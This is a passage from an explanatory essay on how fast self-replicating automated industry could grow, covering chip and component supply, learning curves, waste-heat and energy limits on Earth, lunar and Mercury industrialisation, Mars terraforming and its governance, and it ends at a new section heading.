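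The computing power of chip shipments can also grow faster than the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of the AI chips known as TPUs provided twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, but the number of chips rose by only about 65 percent. The rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips. Binder's model excludes such gains because it holds technology fixed and counts only additional equipment.

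AI companies also grew by taking supplies from other customers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used about 12 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips, which do the calculating. They used more than 90 percent of the high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the logic chips, and of the advanced packaging, which joins memory and logic chips into one unit. They could still get more logic chips by outbidding phone makers, but more memory and packaging required new production capacity.

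All three components have been in short supply since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, but the tightest shortage moved from one to another as suppliers expanded. Packaging was the tightest in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. Memory rose from 52 percent of spending on AI chip components at the start of 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025, Epoch AI calculates.

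This record supports both sides. Shortages of specialised parts did not hold the industry to ordinary growth. It does some of the hardest manufacturing in the world, yet it kept doubling in less than a year while its suppliers struggled to keep up. But it was a small part of a much larger economy, which provided its electricity, construction workers and customers. Spending on AI infrastructure is now close to $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks that any acceleration in chip production would require dramatic economic changes. A self-replicating industry would have to keep growing even after it made up the whole economy, when it could no longer draw resources from other industries by outbidding them.

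Products with easier supply chains have grown more slowly. Davidson and Hadshar point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled in number about every two years at times of high demand, and they take this as a precedent for the first robot doublings. The precedent is fairly good for a single product, but the factories, mines and power stations behind those products grew much less.

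### Learning curves

So far we have treated k as constant, but in practice manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make things as they make more of them. If robots and their factories cost half as much to build, the same effort would produce twice as many, and k would double.

Forethought collected estimates of how many times production has to double before costs halve. The estimates are about three for the whole economy, one to ten for chemicals, and two to ten for energy and farming. Computer chips needed only a fifth of a doubling. For robots, the investment firm ARK Invest estimates one but doesn't publish its data, while Davidson and Hadshar expect between one and five. The table shows what such rates would mean for the first ten doublings, a thousandfold expansion, if the first took a year and there were no construction lag.

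| Doublings needed to halve costs | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 17 hours |
| 3 | 4.4 years | 6.5 weeks |
| 5 | 5.8 years | 3.4 months |
| 10 | 7.5 years | 6.4 months |
| Costs never fall | 10 years | 1 year |

The top row can't be right for anything like present industry, because nobody can design, build and start up a factory in 17 hours. Davidson and Hadshar extend the curves to a billionfold expansion, where their most aggressive case gives a doubling time of less than a second. They don't take that figure literally, but it shows that extending a curve from existing industries without limit can give implausible results.

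The lag formula gives more sensible doubling times. If k rose a thousandfold, from 0.8 to 800, while the lag stayed at three months, the doubling time would be about 16 days, compared with under eight hours without the lag. Lower machine costs alone can't shorten the wait for a new factory. Doubling in days or hours therefore also requires changes in how industry builds things, such as much smaller equipment.

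Learning curves can also flatten. Forethought has since suggested that this happens as a technology approaches its limits, after which further progress requires research to find a new technology. And any necessary part that didn't get cheaper, such as transformers, would limit how fast the whole industry could grow.

### Fruit flies and rats

Davidson and Hadshar used animals to guess how fast an automated industry could ever double. A fruit fly takes about seven days to grow from egg to adult and can lay up to 100 eggs a day. In theory, one pair could become 202 adults in eight days, doubling roughly every 29 hours. Rats, which are stronger and cleverer, can double in about six weeks under good conditions. From this they inferred that the shortest possible doubling time is days or weeks.

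Forethought originally called the fly's doubling rate an upper bound, but a reader objected that evolution wouldn't necessarily produce the fastest possible replicator. Forethought conceded the point and now thinks the true limit could be faster, because engineers may do better than evolution, or slower, because an industry has to build things a fly can't, such as power stations.

The comparison also favors animals because a fly larva eats sugar and protein that plants and microbes have already made, so its doubling time leaves out most of the production chain. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, is a fairer example because it makes its own food, and it can double in a few days. But it only makes more of itself, and nobody knows how much more slowly it would double if it also had to make industrial goods such as copper wire.

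We can therefore learn little from biology about the first decade of an automated economy, which would depend on steelworks, power stations and chip plants. Biology is more relevant to the later nanotechnology stage.

### Measurements that would narrow the range

Researchers could start by testing Binder's method on past periods of forced industrial growth. They could take the tables for a country just before such a period, such as the United States before the Second World War, and calculate how fast its heavy industry could have expanded once planners gave it priority. They would have to account for the limited supply of workers at the time. If actual growth regularly fell well below the calculated maximum even where workers were plentiful, the tables would be missing something important.

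Better data would do more than better theory to test the chip objection. Economists could separate chip plants and the makers of their equipment from the broad electronics and machinery groups, then give each its own costs, imports and construction times. If doubling every year still looked feasible with those numbers, chips would be a much weaker reason for doubt. If the equipment makers could expand by only 20 percent a year however much they were paid, advanced computing would soon limit growth in the rest of the economy.

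To judge whether the factories behind the AI build-out are multiplying, it is better to count wafers, memory units, electrical transformers and megawatts than computing power, which can keep doubling because designs improve. It would also help to know how much of each year's growth came from new plants and how much from supply diverted from other customers.

Once robots can run ordinary factories, machine-tool output should show how fast industry is growing before national income does, because machinery grows first and fastest in Binder's model. If machine-tool output doubled within a year or so and kept doubling as the factories spread, his estimate would look about right. If it rose by a fifth each year despite full order books and willing investors, the toolmakers' waiting lists would show which machine was holding up the others.

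## What heat, energy and materials allow on Earth

An industry that doubled every year would be about a thousand times its original size after ten years, and by then its waste heat alone could make much of Earth too hot to live on. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (TW, or trillions of watts), and nearly all of it ends up as heat. Earth absorbs about 122,000 TW of sunlight. Producing waste heat equal to 1 percent of that would take about 60 times today's energy use. Energy use would reach that level in about two centuries if it grew 2 percent a year, or in just under six years if it doubled annually.

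This assumes that energy use rises in proportion to output. Heavy industry can't become much more energy-efficient. According to Binder, the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that chemistry allows, so perfecting them would let output double only about once without using more energy.

### From heat to warming

Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and a body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature above absolute zero. To shed 1 percent more heat, the surface has to warm by about a quarter of 1 percent of its present 288 kelvin (15 °C), or 0.7 °C. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use a formula that amounts to

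ΔT = 288 × ((1 + h)^(1/4) − 1)

where h is the new heat as a share of the sunlight Earth absorbs. The table applies it to energy from fossil fuels or nuclear power.

| Doublings from today | Energy use | New heat, share of absorbed sunlight | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 TW | 0.02% | 0.01 °C |
| 3 | 160 TW | 0.13% | 0.1 °C |
| 6 | 1,280 TW | 1.05% | 0.75 °C |
| 8 | 5,120 TW | 4.2% | 3 °C |
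| 9 | 10,240 TW | 8.4% | 6 °C |
| 10 | 20,480 TW | 17% | 11 °C |
| 12 | 81,920 TW | 67% | 39 °C |

Waste heat is negligible today, at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have added. After six doublings it would be about 2.5, almost as much as those gases. The formula probably underestimates warming because it omits feedbacks such as extra water vapour in the air. For one projection of waste heat over the United States and western Europe in 2100, the formula gives 0.36 °C of warming, while a climate model gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

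Balbi and Lingam collect warming thresholds from other research. Rapid warming of about 6 °C might collapse the world's biodiversity. At 12 °C of warming, large regions would become too hot for people and most other mammals, and at about 42 °C Earth could start losing its water to space. An industry that doubled every year would pass from the first threshold to the last in little more than three years. The upper ocean takes decades to warm fully and the deep ocean takes many centuries, so the industry could also pass a dangerous level well before the full warming appeared.

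Engineers could cancel some of the heat by making Earth more reflective. Raising the share of sunlight it reflects from 30 to 30.7 percent would offset six doublings. Offsetting ten doublings would require reflecting about 42 percent, and an eleventh would double the required increase.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* that if energy use grew 15 percent a year, as AI's electricity use has recently, waste heat would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out that people could not survive nearly that long. The estimate also applies AI's growth rate to all the energy people use, although AI used only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024 and, at 15 percent a year, would need about 40 years to match today's total energy use. The calculation is more useful as a count of doublings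 in energy use. It puts the boiling point about 14 doublings away, or 13 if Earth starts at its actual surface temperature instead of the 255 kelvin that Nachtrieb and Smith use.

### Why the source of the energy matters

Coal, oil and uranium hold energy that would otherwise have stayed in the ground, so using them adds heat to the Earth's surface. Fusion also adds heat. Its fuel, the heavy hydrogen in seawater, could supply today's energy use for about 25 billion years. If energy use doubled every year, the fuel would last 34 years, but heat would become a problem decades before it ran out.

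Solar panels on the ground mostly move heat that sunlight would have produced anyway. Sunlight that falls on a bare roof warms the roof, but if a panel turns some of it into electricity, that energy becomes heat in a factory instead. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) therefore calls solar power for computing "thermodynamically safe".

Solar panels can heat the planet because they are often darker than what they cover. If bright desert sand reflects 35 of every 100 watts of sunlight and a panel reflects only 10, covering the sand makes Earth absorb 25 more watts. At 20 percent efficiency, the panel supplies 20 watts of electricity. A nuclear plant that turned a third of its heat into electricity would release 60 watts of new heat to supply the same 20. Desert solar therefore adds less than half as much heat as nuclear power, but still a noticeable amount. On the open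 sea, which reflects very little sunlight, panels might add no heat.

*Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) calls carbon-free energy a "temporary palliative" because further growth would keep heating the air. This is true of fusion and fission, but the warming from ground solar has a maximum. If Earth absorbed all the sunlight that reached it, the formula gives about 27 °C of warming. That would be a disaster, but it could happen only if panels also replaced the clouds, which reflect sunlight back to space.

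### How much sunlight there is

Davidson and colleagues estimate that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy the economy now captures, which is between eleven and twelve doublings. Other estimates are much lower, mainly because they assume less land and less efficient panels.

| Ceiling | Times today's energy use | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Solar after limits on land use and efficiency | 12 | 3.6 |
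| The same, if everything ran on electricity | 27 | 4.8 |
| Binder's thin panels on all land | 300 | 8.2 |
| Davidson and colleagues | 3,000 | 11.6 |
| All sunlight that hits Earth | 8,600 | 13.1 |

The first two rows come from *A fundamental look at supply side energy reserves for the planet* (2022), which puts the sunlight reaching the surface at 79,000 TW. Supplying 3,000 times today's energy would take about three quarters of that. The panels would have to cover nearly everything, including the oceans, and be almost four times as efficient as today's. The 3,000 figure is best read as what is physically possible, while twelve times today's energy is closer to what people might accept if they still wanted farms and forests.

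The gap between 12 and 3,000 is eight doublings, which would take nearly three centuries at 2 percent annual growth but eight years with annual doubling. Which figure is right would therefore matter much more at the slower rate. Solar power also starts from a low base. Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* puts its average output at about 240 gigawatts of electricity, which would have to double 18 times to reach the estimate by Davidson and colleagues.

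Even the lowest ceiling allows a lot of material comfort. Binder estimates that four doublings would be enough to give everyone the physical output behind a wealthy American's life. They would warm Earth by about 0.2 °C if none of the energy were solar.

### Limits on size and limits on speed

Heat and sunlight limit how large an industry can become, but do little to slow its growth toward that size. An exponentially growing industry that is one doubling away from the limit still uses only half of what the limit allows. By contrast, a limit on the growth rate slows an industry from the start, however small it is.

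In *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999), Robert Freitas, who worked on NASA's lunar factory, used Earth's heat balance to calculate the maximum total mass of tiny self-copying machines that could be active at once. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), he calculated how heat would limit the speed at which they could turn living matter into copies, assuming they used about 100 megajoules of energy per kilogram processed. At that rate, machines within the 1 percent heat budget of 1,220 TW could process about 390 billion tonnes a year. Everything people have built weighs roughly 1.1 trillion tonnes, so the machines could in principle replace it all in about three years.

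Energy payback time is the most important limit on how fast solar power can grow. A power system that puts all its energy into building more of itself doubles in about 0.69 times its payback time, and no economy that runs on it can keep doubling faster. In the fourth part of his series, Binder applies the same test to other industries, asking how long each would take to make enough of its product to replace the equipment and materials used to make it.

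| Industry, with present technology | Payback | Fastest doubling it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity from solar panels | 19 months | 13 months |
| Oil and gas | 41 days | 28 days |
| Electricity from today's mix | 30 days | 21 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 20 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 13 days |

The whole economy grows more slowly than any of these rows suggests, because it has to expand every industry at once. Ignoring construction delays, Binder's automated economy could double in about 7 months with today's energy sources and 17 months with solar panels. Free energy would only cut the 7 months to between 5 and 6, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

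Today's solar panels take a long time to generate as much energy as it took to make them, because companies build them to last for decades. Binder sketches a panel made of plastic film, like the sheets that farmers lay over soil, which would weigh about 100 grams per square metre and last a year. With iron-air batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. Including the energy for the factories and the delays in building them, it could double in about 16 days. With factories like today's, doubling would take about a month.

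If this works, energy payback would allow a doubling every few weeks instead of every year. Binder developed the design with the AI model Claude, and it exists only on paper. Perovskite, the light-absorbing material, is not yet used on a large scale. Researchers have tested the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours, but it would need to last a year. Binder thinks robots and chips, which have longer supply chains, might limit growth more than energy does.

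### Oil, copper and rarer things

Oil would run short before sunlight did. People have already extracted about half of the oil they can recover with current technology, leaving about 1.5 trillion barrels. Binder estimates that building today's factories, roads and machines took about 500 billion barrels. Building as much again would take 700 billion to 1 trillion, including the fuel people would burn in the meantime. An economy five times as large as today's would need 2.5 to 3.5 trillion, so with present methods there is enough oil to double the economy once but not to grow it much further.

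Natural gas could last for about three doublings. Coal could last for many, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. One reader replied to Binder that companies already turn gas and coal into liquid fuel, and that an automated industry would need less oil for other purposes. Binder agreed that his limit applies only to today's production methods. Substitute fuels and lower demand would solve the oil shortage but not the problem of carbon dioxide emissions, so an industry that kept doubling would still have to switch to slower-growing energy sources fairly soon.

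Metals are different because using them doesn't destroy them. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in buildings and machines, so doubling the stock means mining about that much again. As mining continues, the ore gets poorer, falling from about 2 percent copper in 1900 to about 0.5 percent today. Binder expects the poorest ore in use to fall to 0.25 percent in an economy five times as large, which would double the mining equipment needed per tonne of copper. In an economy ten times as large, the poorest ore would approach 0.15 percent.

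Extracting copper from rock that contains less than about 0.1 percent of it might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy, because the copper atoms there tend to sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock instead of forming grains that a mill can separate. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. It makes up about 8 percent of Earth's crust, and an aluminium cable weighs half as much as a copper one that carries the same current, though it is thicker. Binder calculates that scarcer metal ores would lengthen the doubling time by only about a week over the first several doublings.

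Some shortages may be harder to overcome. The reader who brought up liquid fuel from gas and coal also calculated that extracting the present supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the economy produces. Industry would use less as prices rose, but gold is important in electronics. The panels in Binder's estimate would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 TW, only five times today's energy use. Iodine is available from seawater, and he thinks designs without caesium should be possible, but his estimate isn't based on those designs.

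For the next few years, access to refineries matters more than access to ore. According to the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025), China does 80 to 90 percent of the world's refining of silicon, gallium and rare earths, and it has restricted exports of gallium since 2023. A country with plenty of ore could still be unable to double its industry because a rival had the refineries.

### The thermodynamic critique

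In *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth*, Carsten Herrmann-Pillath argues that physics rules out explosive growth. He reasons that computers must give off heat when they erase information, and that real computers give off more than the theoretical minimum because they work at finite speed. When chips become more efficient, people run more of them, so total energy use still rises. Faster growth also makes products obsolete sooner, so the economy uses more material.

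The argument is strongest when applied to all production, not just AI. Making steel, moving goods and computing each require a minimum amount of energy. Once engineers get close to that minimum, more physical output requires more energy, which eventually produces too much heat for a planet of fixed size. No invention, including a smarter AI, can avoid this limit on Earth. Exponential growth in physical output must therefore end here, probably after about six to ten doublings, based on the heat table.

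Herrmann-Pillath's conclusion goes further than this. Six doublings are a roughly 60-fold expansion, which most people would call explosive. Computing also has more room to grow than steel. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chips could become about a million times more efficient before reaching the minimum. Even if real machines stopped a thousand times short of it, their efficiency could still double about ten times. Herrmann-Pillath also suggests that no computer may be able to find the best possible design for AI. That may be true, but engineers have improved chips for decades without knowing the best possible design.

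If energy use grew 30 percent a year, it would rise 60-fold in about 16 years, so explosive growth that began in the 2040s could reach the heat limit well before 2100. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that physical limits are very unlikely to block explosive growth this century, because the economy is so far from them. The limits probably wouldn't stop such growth from starting, but they could still constrain it later in the century.

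Cutting energy waste elsewhere would make very little room for an automated industry to grow. Zhu and Zhu hope that AI would make room for itself this way, for instance by finding better routes for ships. Even saving all the energy that people use today would free 20 TW, which is only enough for an automated industry that already used 20 TW to double once.

### Finding the real limits

The heat calculations are fairly certain. The main unknown is how much energy an automated industry would need for each unit of output, which operators could measure directly in the first such factories. If output doubled several times while energy use rose much more slowly, the economy would reach the limits later than the tables indicate. Energy use might instead rise faster than output at first, because a self-copying economy would produce more metal and machinery and fewer services.

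Climate scientists could run full climate models with 1,000 TW of waste heat concentrated where industry would be, and compare the results with runs in which solar panels in deserts and at sea supply the same power. This would replace a global-average formula with regional forecasts and show how far solar power postpones the problem.

A team could test Binder's panel fairly cheaply by rolling out a hectare of it, leaving it in the weather for a year, and counting all the energy that went into the film, cables and batteries. If the panel generated that much energy within a few weeks, energy would largely stop being a limit on annual doubling. If the film failed after two months, or the batteries needed expensive catalysts, solar power would again allow at best one doubling every year or so.

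## Whether self-replicating machines could industrialise space or terraform Mars

An industry that had reached Earth's heat limit could keep growing in space, where its waste heat would not warm Earth. Energy is also plentiful there, since the Sun emits about two billion times as much as reaches Earth. Rockets could lift only a tiny part of such an industry, so the main proposals start with a small set of machines that would build the rest from local rock.

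### Starting small on the Moon

NASA's 1980 design would have landed 100 tonnes of machinery. Four NASA scientists and engineers later proposed a cheaper plan (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016, *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*), first published in 2013. It would land as little as 12 tonnes over about 20 years. The first machines could not copy themselves, but would make crude alloys from lunar soil and build a second set that was worse than the first and two and a half times as heavy. Later sets would improve, rather as if industry restarted with the machines of the 1700s and advanced with instructions from Earth. The sixth generation would make everything it needed, including chips.

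The first set weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes five excavators, three humanoid robots and eight 3D printers. If each printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour and has power 70 percent of the time, the eight together make about 25 tonnes a year. The second set would weigh about 19 tonnes, so the printers could make its parts in nine or ten months.

At half that pace, the 12 tonnes of equipment would grow to 156 tonnes, with 60 robots. At full pace, Earth would have to send 41 tonnes, because a faster-growing industry needs more imported electronics before it can make its own. But the industry would end up with up to 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots.

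These results depend heavily on a few inputs. Commercial printers at the time made only 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour, and at that speed one generation could take ten years. Cutting the share of hours with sunlight from 70 to 40 percent shrinks the final industry more than tenfold. Metzger and colleagues think robots could speed up production by casting parts in printed moulds. That seems reasonable, but nobody has tried it on the Moon.

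The study puts the cost of launch to low Earth orbit at about half a billion dollars. This excludes the cost of developing the machines, landing them and paying people to steer the robots from Earth. Steering 100,000 robots for 70 percent of the time would take about 300,000 operators working 40-hour weeks. The plan avoids this by having the robots work with almost no human control by the sixth generation.

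After that, six spacecraft would carry 72 tonnes of equipment to the asteroid belt. Industry there would use more energy than the United States within 11 years, and a million times as much 12 years later. The study's spreadsheet models only the lunar industry, and the rest comes from assuming that energy use triples every year for more than two decades.

### Taking Mercury apart

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) set out to show that people could one day send self-copying probes to other galaxies. They proposed powering the probe launches by taking Mercury apart and turning it into solar collectors around the Sun. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, by thequantummilkman, describes the feedback loop before criticising it. Machines launch material from Mercury, and the material is made into collectors that power more launches. Each round takes about five years,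 and the whole job takes roughly three decades.

The loop is essential because lifting all of Mercury's mass out of its own gravity takes about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The sunlight that falls on Mercury would take about 340,000 years to supply that much energy, while the Sun's total output would supply it in under an hour and a half.

Armstrong and Sandberg make two large assumptions: that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does, and that any task that can be performed can be automated. They expect such technology "over the next few millennia", so the three decades begin only once it exists. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* treats their work as a striking example of exploratory engineering, the study of machines that physics allows but nobody can build yet. Armstrong and Sandberg call showing that physics allows something the easy part, and it is much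 harder to estimate when anyone could build it.

Heat is also a problem. Suppose the machines released one joule of heat on Mercury for every ten they put into lifting rock. If the work took thirty years, that heat would keep the surface at about 2,300 °C, far above the melting point of iron. Keeping the surface at 700 °C would lengthen the work to about 1,500 years, unless the launched rock or radiators in orbit carried much of the heat away.

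Collecting most of the Sun's energy would not require the whole planet, though. At 700 °C, machines could remove the outermost 1 percent in about 25 years. If all of that rock were usable, it would make a complete shell of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun, weighing about 80 grams per square metre. That is a little lighter than the plastic-film panel that Binder sketched for Earth. The heat problem is therefore a weaker objection to collecting most of the Sun's energy within decades of having such machines than it is to dismantling Mercury.

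### Warming Mars

Mars averages about −63 °C, and its air is nearly all carbon dioxide, at less than 1 percent of Earth's sea-level pressure. An old plan for terraforming Mars was to release its frozen and buried carbon dioxide, which would trap heat and thicken the air.

Mars doesn't seem to have enough carbon dioxide to be terraformed. Jakosky and Edwards (2018), in *Inventory of CO2 available for terraforming Mars*, used spacecraft measurements to add up the planet's reserves. They concluded that releasing all of the gas would not provide much warming, and that most of it is out of reach. Turyshev (2026), in *Terraforming Mars*, takes 20 millibars as a typical estimate of the accessible supply, which would warm Mars by less than 10 °C. People need about 63 millibars of pressure just to stop their body fluids from boiling. According to NASA's summary of the 2018 study, *Mars terraforming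 not possible using present-day technology* (2018), importing the missing gas would take many thousands of comets and asteroids. Mars's natural release of gas would take about 10 million years to double its atmosphere.

Engineered dust might warm Mars with much less material than strong greenhouse gases, which would require about 100 billion tonnes of fluorine, an element that is scarce on the Martian surface. Natural Martian dust cools the surface by day, but Ansari and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility of keeping Mars warm with nanoparticles*, proposed particles shaped to let sunlight in and block outgoing heat. A factory releasing 30 litres of these particles a second would use a little under 3 million tonnes of material a year.

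How much this would warm Mars depends on how long the particles stay up, which nobody has measured there. Turyshev calculates that if they stayed up for 30 to 100 days, such a factory would keep only 1.6 to 5.4 milligrams above each square metre. *A research roadmap for assessing the feasibility of warming Mars* (Kite, Essunfeld and colleagues, 2026) cites climate models in which 2 milligrams per square metre gives about 4 °C of warming. If the particles stayed up for ten years, the same factory could sustain enough of them for tens of degrees of warming.

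A newer simulation, *3D Global Climate Simulations of Synthetic Mars Warming* (2026), replaces all the natural dust with aluminium particles, then follows the climate for a Martian year without adding more. Earlier models assumed either a fixed layer of particles or a constant supply.

Kite and colleagues estimate that 35 °C of warming, enough for a warm season over large areas, would cost $14 billion to $46 billion a year. They warn that the true cost could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that the price of landing cargo on Mars falls from $100,000 to $2,000 a kilogram, and that clumping doesn't shorten the particles' lifetime.

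Smaller projects would be cheaper. About three centimetres of aerogel, a very light insulating solid, can warm the ground beneath it by more than 60 °C. Shipping enough aerogel to Mars to cover a square kilometre would still cost about $6 billion, so covering a large area would require making it there.

DeBenedictis, Kite and colleagues (2025), in *The case for Mars terraforming research*, argue for studying terraforming before anyone decides whether to do it. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Is terraforming Mars possible?* (2025) describes a sequence in which people would first warm Mars, then introduce engineered microbes that would slowly build up oxygen. David's *Mars Terraforming* quotes the paper as calling full terraforming at least "a multicentury project".

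### What 45 doublings leave out

Self-replication seems to make those centuries unnecessary. A Martian atmosphere at Earth's pressure would weigh about 4 × 10¹⁸ kilograms. A 100-tonne seed factory that doubled every year would reach that mass in 45 years.

But the machines need power. The first set in the lunar plan uses about 8.4 kilowatts per tonne. The table shows what would happen if machines on Mars used as much per tonne.

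| Year | Mass of machines | Power needed | Compared with all sunlight reaching Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 tonnes | 0.8 megawatts | negligible |
| 20 | 105 million tonnes | 0.9 TW | 0.004% |
| 30 | 107 billion tonnes | 900 TW | 4% |
| 35 | 3.4 trillion tonnes | 29,000 TW | 1.4 times |
| 45 | 3,500 trillion tonnes | 29 million TW | 1,400 times |

Growth on Martian sunlight would therefore stop before year 35, even if the panels covered the whole planet and wasted nothing. More efficient machines would extend growth by only a few years, because halving their power use allows just one more doubling.

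Even a large mass of machines would still have to make breathable air. People would need about 0.2 bar of oxygen, and the obvious source is water. Turyshev's figures imply that splitting enough water takes at least 1.15 × 10²⁵ joules of electricity, or about 1.4 × 10²⁵ if the plant also has to supply the heat that the reaction absorbs. This equals all the sunlight that reaches Mars in 17 to 21 years, used at perfect efficiency. With ordinary solar panels over the entire surface, the job would take more than a century.

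Turyshev calculates that making the oxygen over a thousand years would take 380 TW, about 19 times the power people use today. Solar panels supplying that much would cover an eighth of Mars. The industry in the table would pass 380 TW in year 29, but making the oxygen at that power would still take a thousand years. Doubling shortens the construction phase, while the time needed to make the oxygen depends on the power supply. Collectors in space or fusion plants could speed it up, though making the oxygen in a decade would take more power than all the sunlight Mars receives.

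Rust-forming minerals in the top 100 metres of ground could also absorb about as much oxygen as the new atmosphere would hold, although only where air could reach them. Nearly pure oxygen makes fires dangerous, so an Earth-like atmosphere needs a gas such as nitrogen to dilute it. The top 100 metres could supply half a bar of nitrogen only if the ground were almost 7 percent nitrogen everywhere, which Turyshev considers implausible. Importing the nitrogen would mean moving about 2 × 10¹⁸ kilograms between worlds.

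Microbes and plants already copy themselves, but they would be slow to add oxygen to Mars's atmosphere. Even if Mars were as productive per square metre as Earth is on average, oxygen would build up only as fast as dead matter was buried before it could decay. If one part in a thousand stayed buried, the build-up would take about 10 million years.

Turyshev finds no credible route to an open-air Mars with the industry he thinks plausible this century. Self-replicating industry would weaken the part of his argument that rests on industrial scale, but not the part about sunlight, nitrogen and rock. He is more hopeful about covering areas of Mars with roofs. An open atmosphere weighs about 6,400 times as much as the air under a three-metre ceiling over the same area at the same pressure. Self-replication would also help most with this approach, because the main job would be manufacturing enough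 roofing.

### Copying errors and control at a distance

Errors can build up over forty-five generations. If each generation of machine tools were 5 percent less precise than its parents, the forty-fifth would be a tenth as precise as the first. Factories can avoid this by checking their tools against a fixed standard, such as the wavelength of a laser, instead of against the previous generation.

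Errors in the instructions are easier to handle. Computers can detect nearly every accidental change in a file, and a factory could reject instructions without a valid digital signature. Evolution would also be slow at first. A faulty line of machines that doubled every 11 months instead of every 12 would grow only about 17 times as much as the others in 45 years. A line that failed to stop when ordered would be more dangerous, because it could keep doubling after the others had stopped.

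Commands from Earth would take time to reach robots in space. A radio signal takes about 2.5 seconds to travel to the Moon and back. Metzger and colleagues would have operators work in a simulation of the site, and the real robot would then copy their actions as closely as it can. The round trip to Mars takes between about 6 and 44 minutes, so a robot there would have to handle problems such as a dropped bolt on its own. AI is starting to provide some of this autonomy. Kite and colleagues note that a large language model recently planned a 400-metre drive for a NASA rover. But driving across open ground is much easier than repairing a smelter, and they write that factories on Mars would need robots much more capable than those standard on Earth.

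People living nearby could steer the machines without the signal delay from Earth. They would also bring far more microbes than robots do, which would make it harder to keep Mars clean for scientists looking for life.

### Who may decide

People also disagree about whether anyone should terraform Mars. The planet may have undiscovered life, perhaps deep underground, that life from Earth could outcompete. Some philosophers think the Martian desert, shaped over four billion years, has value in itself. Others think the money and attention would be better spent on Earth. Supporters answer that a lifeless planet would be worth more with life on it.

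The case for searching Mars for life before warming it is strong whichever side is right. Kite and colleagues cite an estimate that robots could search most of the remaining places where life might survive for a few billion dollars, which is less than the cost of one year of warming. Scientists could never repeat the search on an untouched planet once microbes from Earth had spread across Mars.

The Outer Space Treaty, which every spacefaring country has ratified, requires its members to explore space for the benefit of all countries and to avoid harmful contamination. It also makes each country responsible for what it launches, including private missions. The Committee on Space Research, an international scientific body, recommends how clean spacecraft should be, and the major space agencies follow its advice.

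Neither was designed for a factory that copies itself. A country could launch a clean 100-tonne seed under present rules, and the climate would change only decades later. Kite and colleagues think small tests and local warming could go ahead under existing law, while changing the climate of a region or the planet would almost certainly need international agreement. That distinction is easier to apply to a greenhouse than to a growing industry, because nobody can say in advance which doubling will turn a local project into a global one. An agreement could instead limit the total mass of machines, or require permission for each new generation.

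Countries would face pressure to start without one. Metzger and colleagues warn that the first country to control a self-expanding space industry would keep its lead over any that began later. Warming Mars could also become irreversible in practice. Kite and colleagues want every test to be reversible, but they accept that once people depended on a warmer Mars, nobody would want to let it freeze again.

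### What engineers have shown so far

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Make oxygen from Martian air | MOXIE, an instrument on a NASA rover, made roughly 100 grams |
| Extract oxygen from Moon-like soil | NASA and its partners tested equipment on a Hawaiian volcano in 2008 and 2010 |
| Travel on the pressure of sunlight | Japan's IKAROS spacecraft did so |
| Make particles that could warm Mars | Laboratory batches of metal particles absorb infrared light as models predicted |
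| Grow shelters from plastic that microbes make | Photosynthetic organisms have grown inside such plastic in a Mars chamber, but nobody has completed the cycle |
| Keep warming particles aloft on Mars | Not shown |
| Refine metal and make machines on another world | Not shown |
| Copy a whole set of machines there | Not shown |

The first row falls short of a breathable atmosphere by a factor of about 10¹⁹. The last two rows matter more, though, because a factory that could copy itself would close much of that gap through repeated copying.

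Several doubts about Mars could be tested cheaply. Kite and colleagues think laboratory work and simulations costing less than $1 million could show whether any particle is likely to stay airborne for half a year. If none is, they would give up on warming the whole planet with dust. A later mission could release 100 grams of particles on Mars and track them, for tens of millions of dollars. Researchers could also try to complete the plastic cycle in a chamber that simulates Mars, by growing the organisms, extracting the plastic, building a second shelter and starting again. Even if that worked, Kite and colleagues expect covering the first square kilometre of Mars to take more than ten years.

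The claim that self-replicating machines could industrialise space needs the same test as a factory on Earth, in which a set of machines builds a working copy of itself. The Moon is the best place in space to run this test because help could arrive within a few days. The plan by Metzger and colleagues would deserve serious funding if one small set made its own weight in working parts within a year and those parts could build a second set. The 45 doublings would never begin if dust wore out the printers before they had replaced themselves.

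## Whether abundant production would end scarcity

If self-copying factories worked, people could have far more goods than they have now. Ending scarcity could mean that nobody is poor, that nobody has to work, or that nobody lacks anything they want. Cheap production could end poverty even if people still had to work. It could also make work unnecessary without giving everyone everything they want, such as a house on the beach.

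### Keynes's forecast

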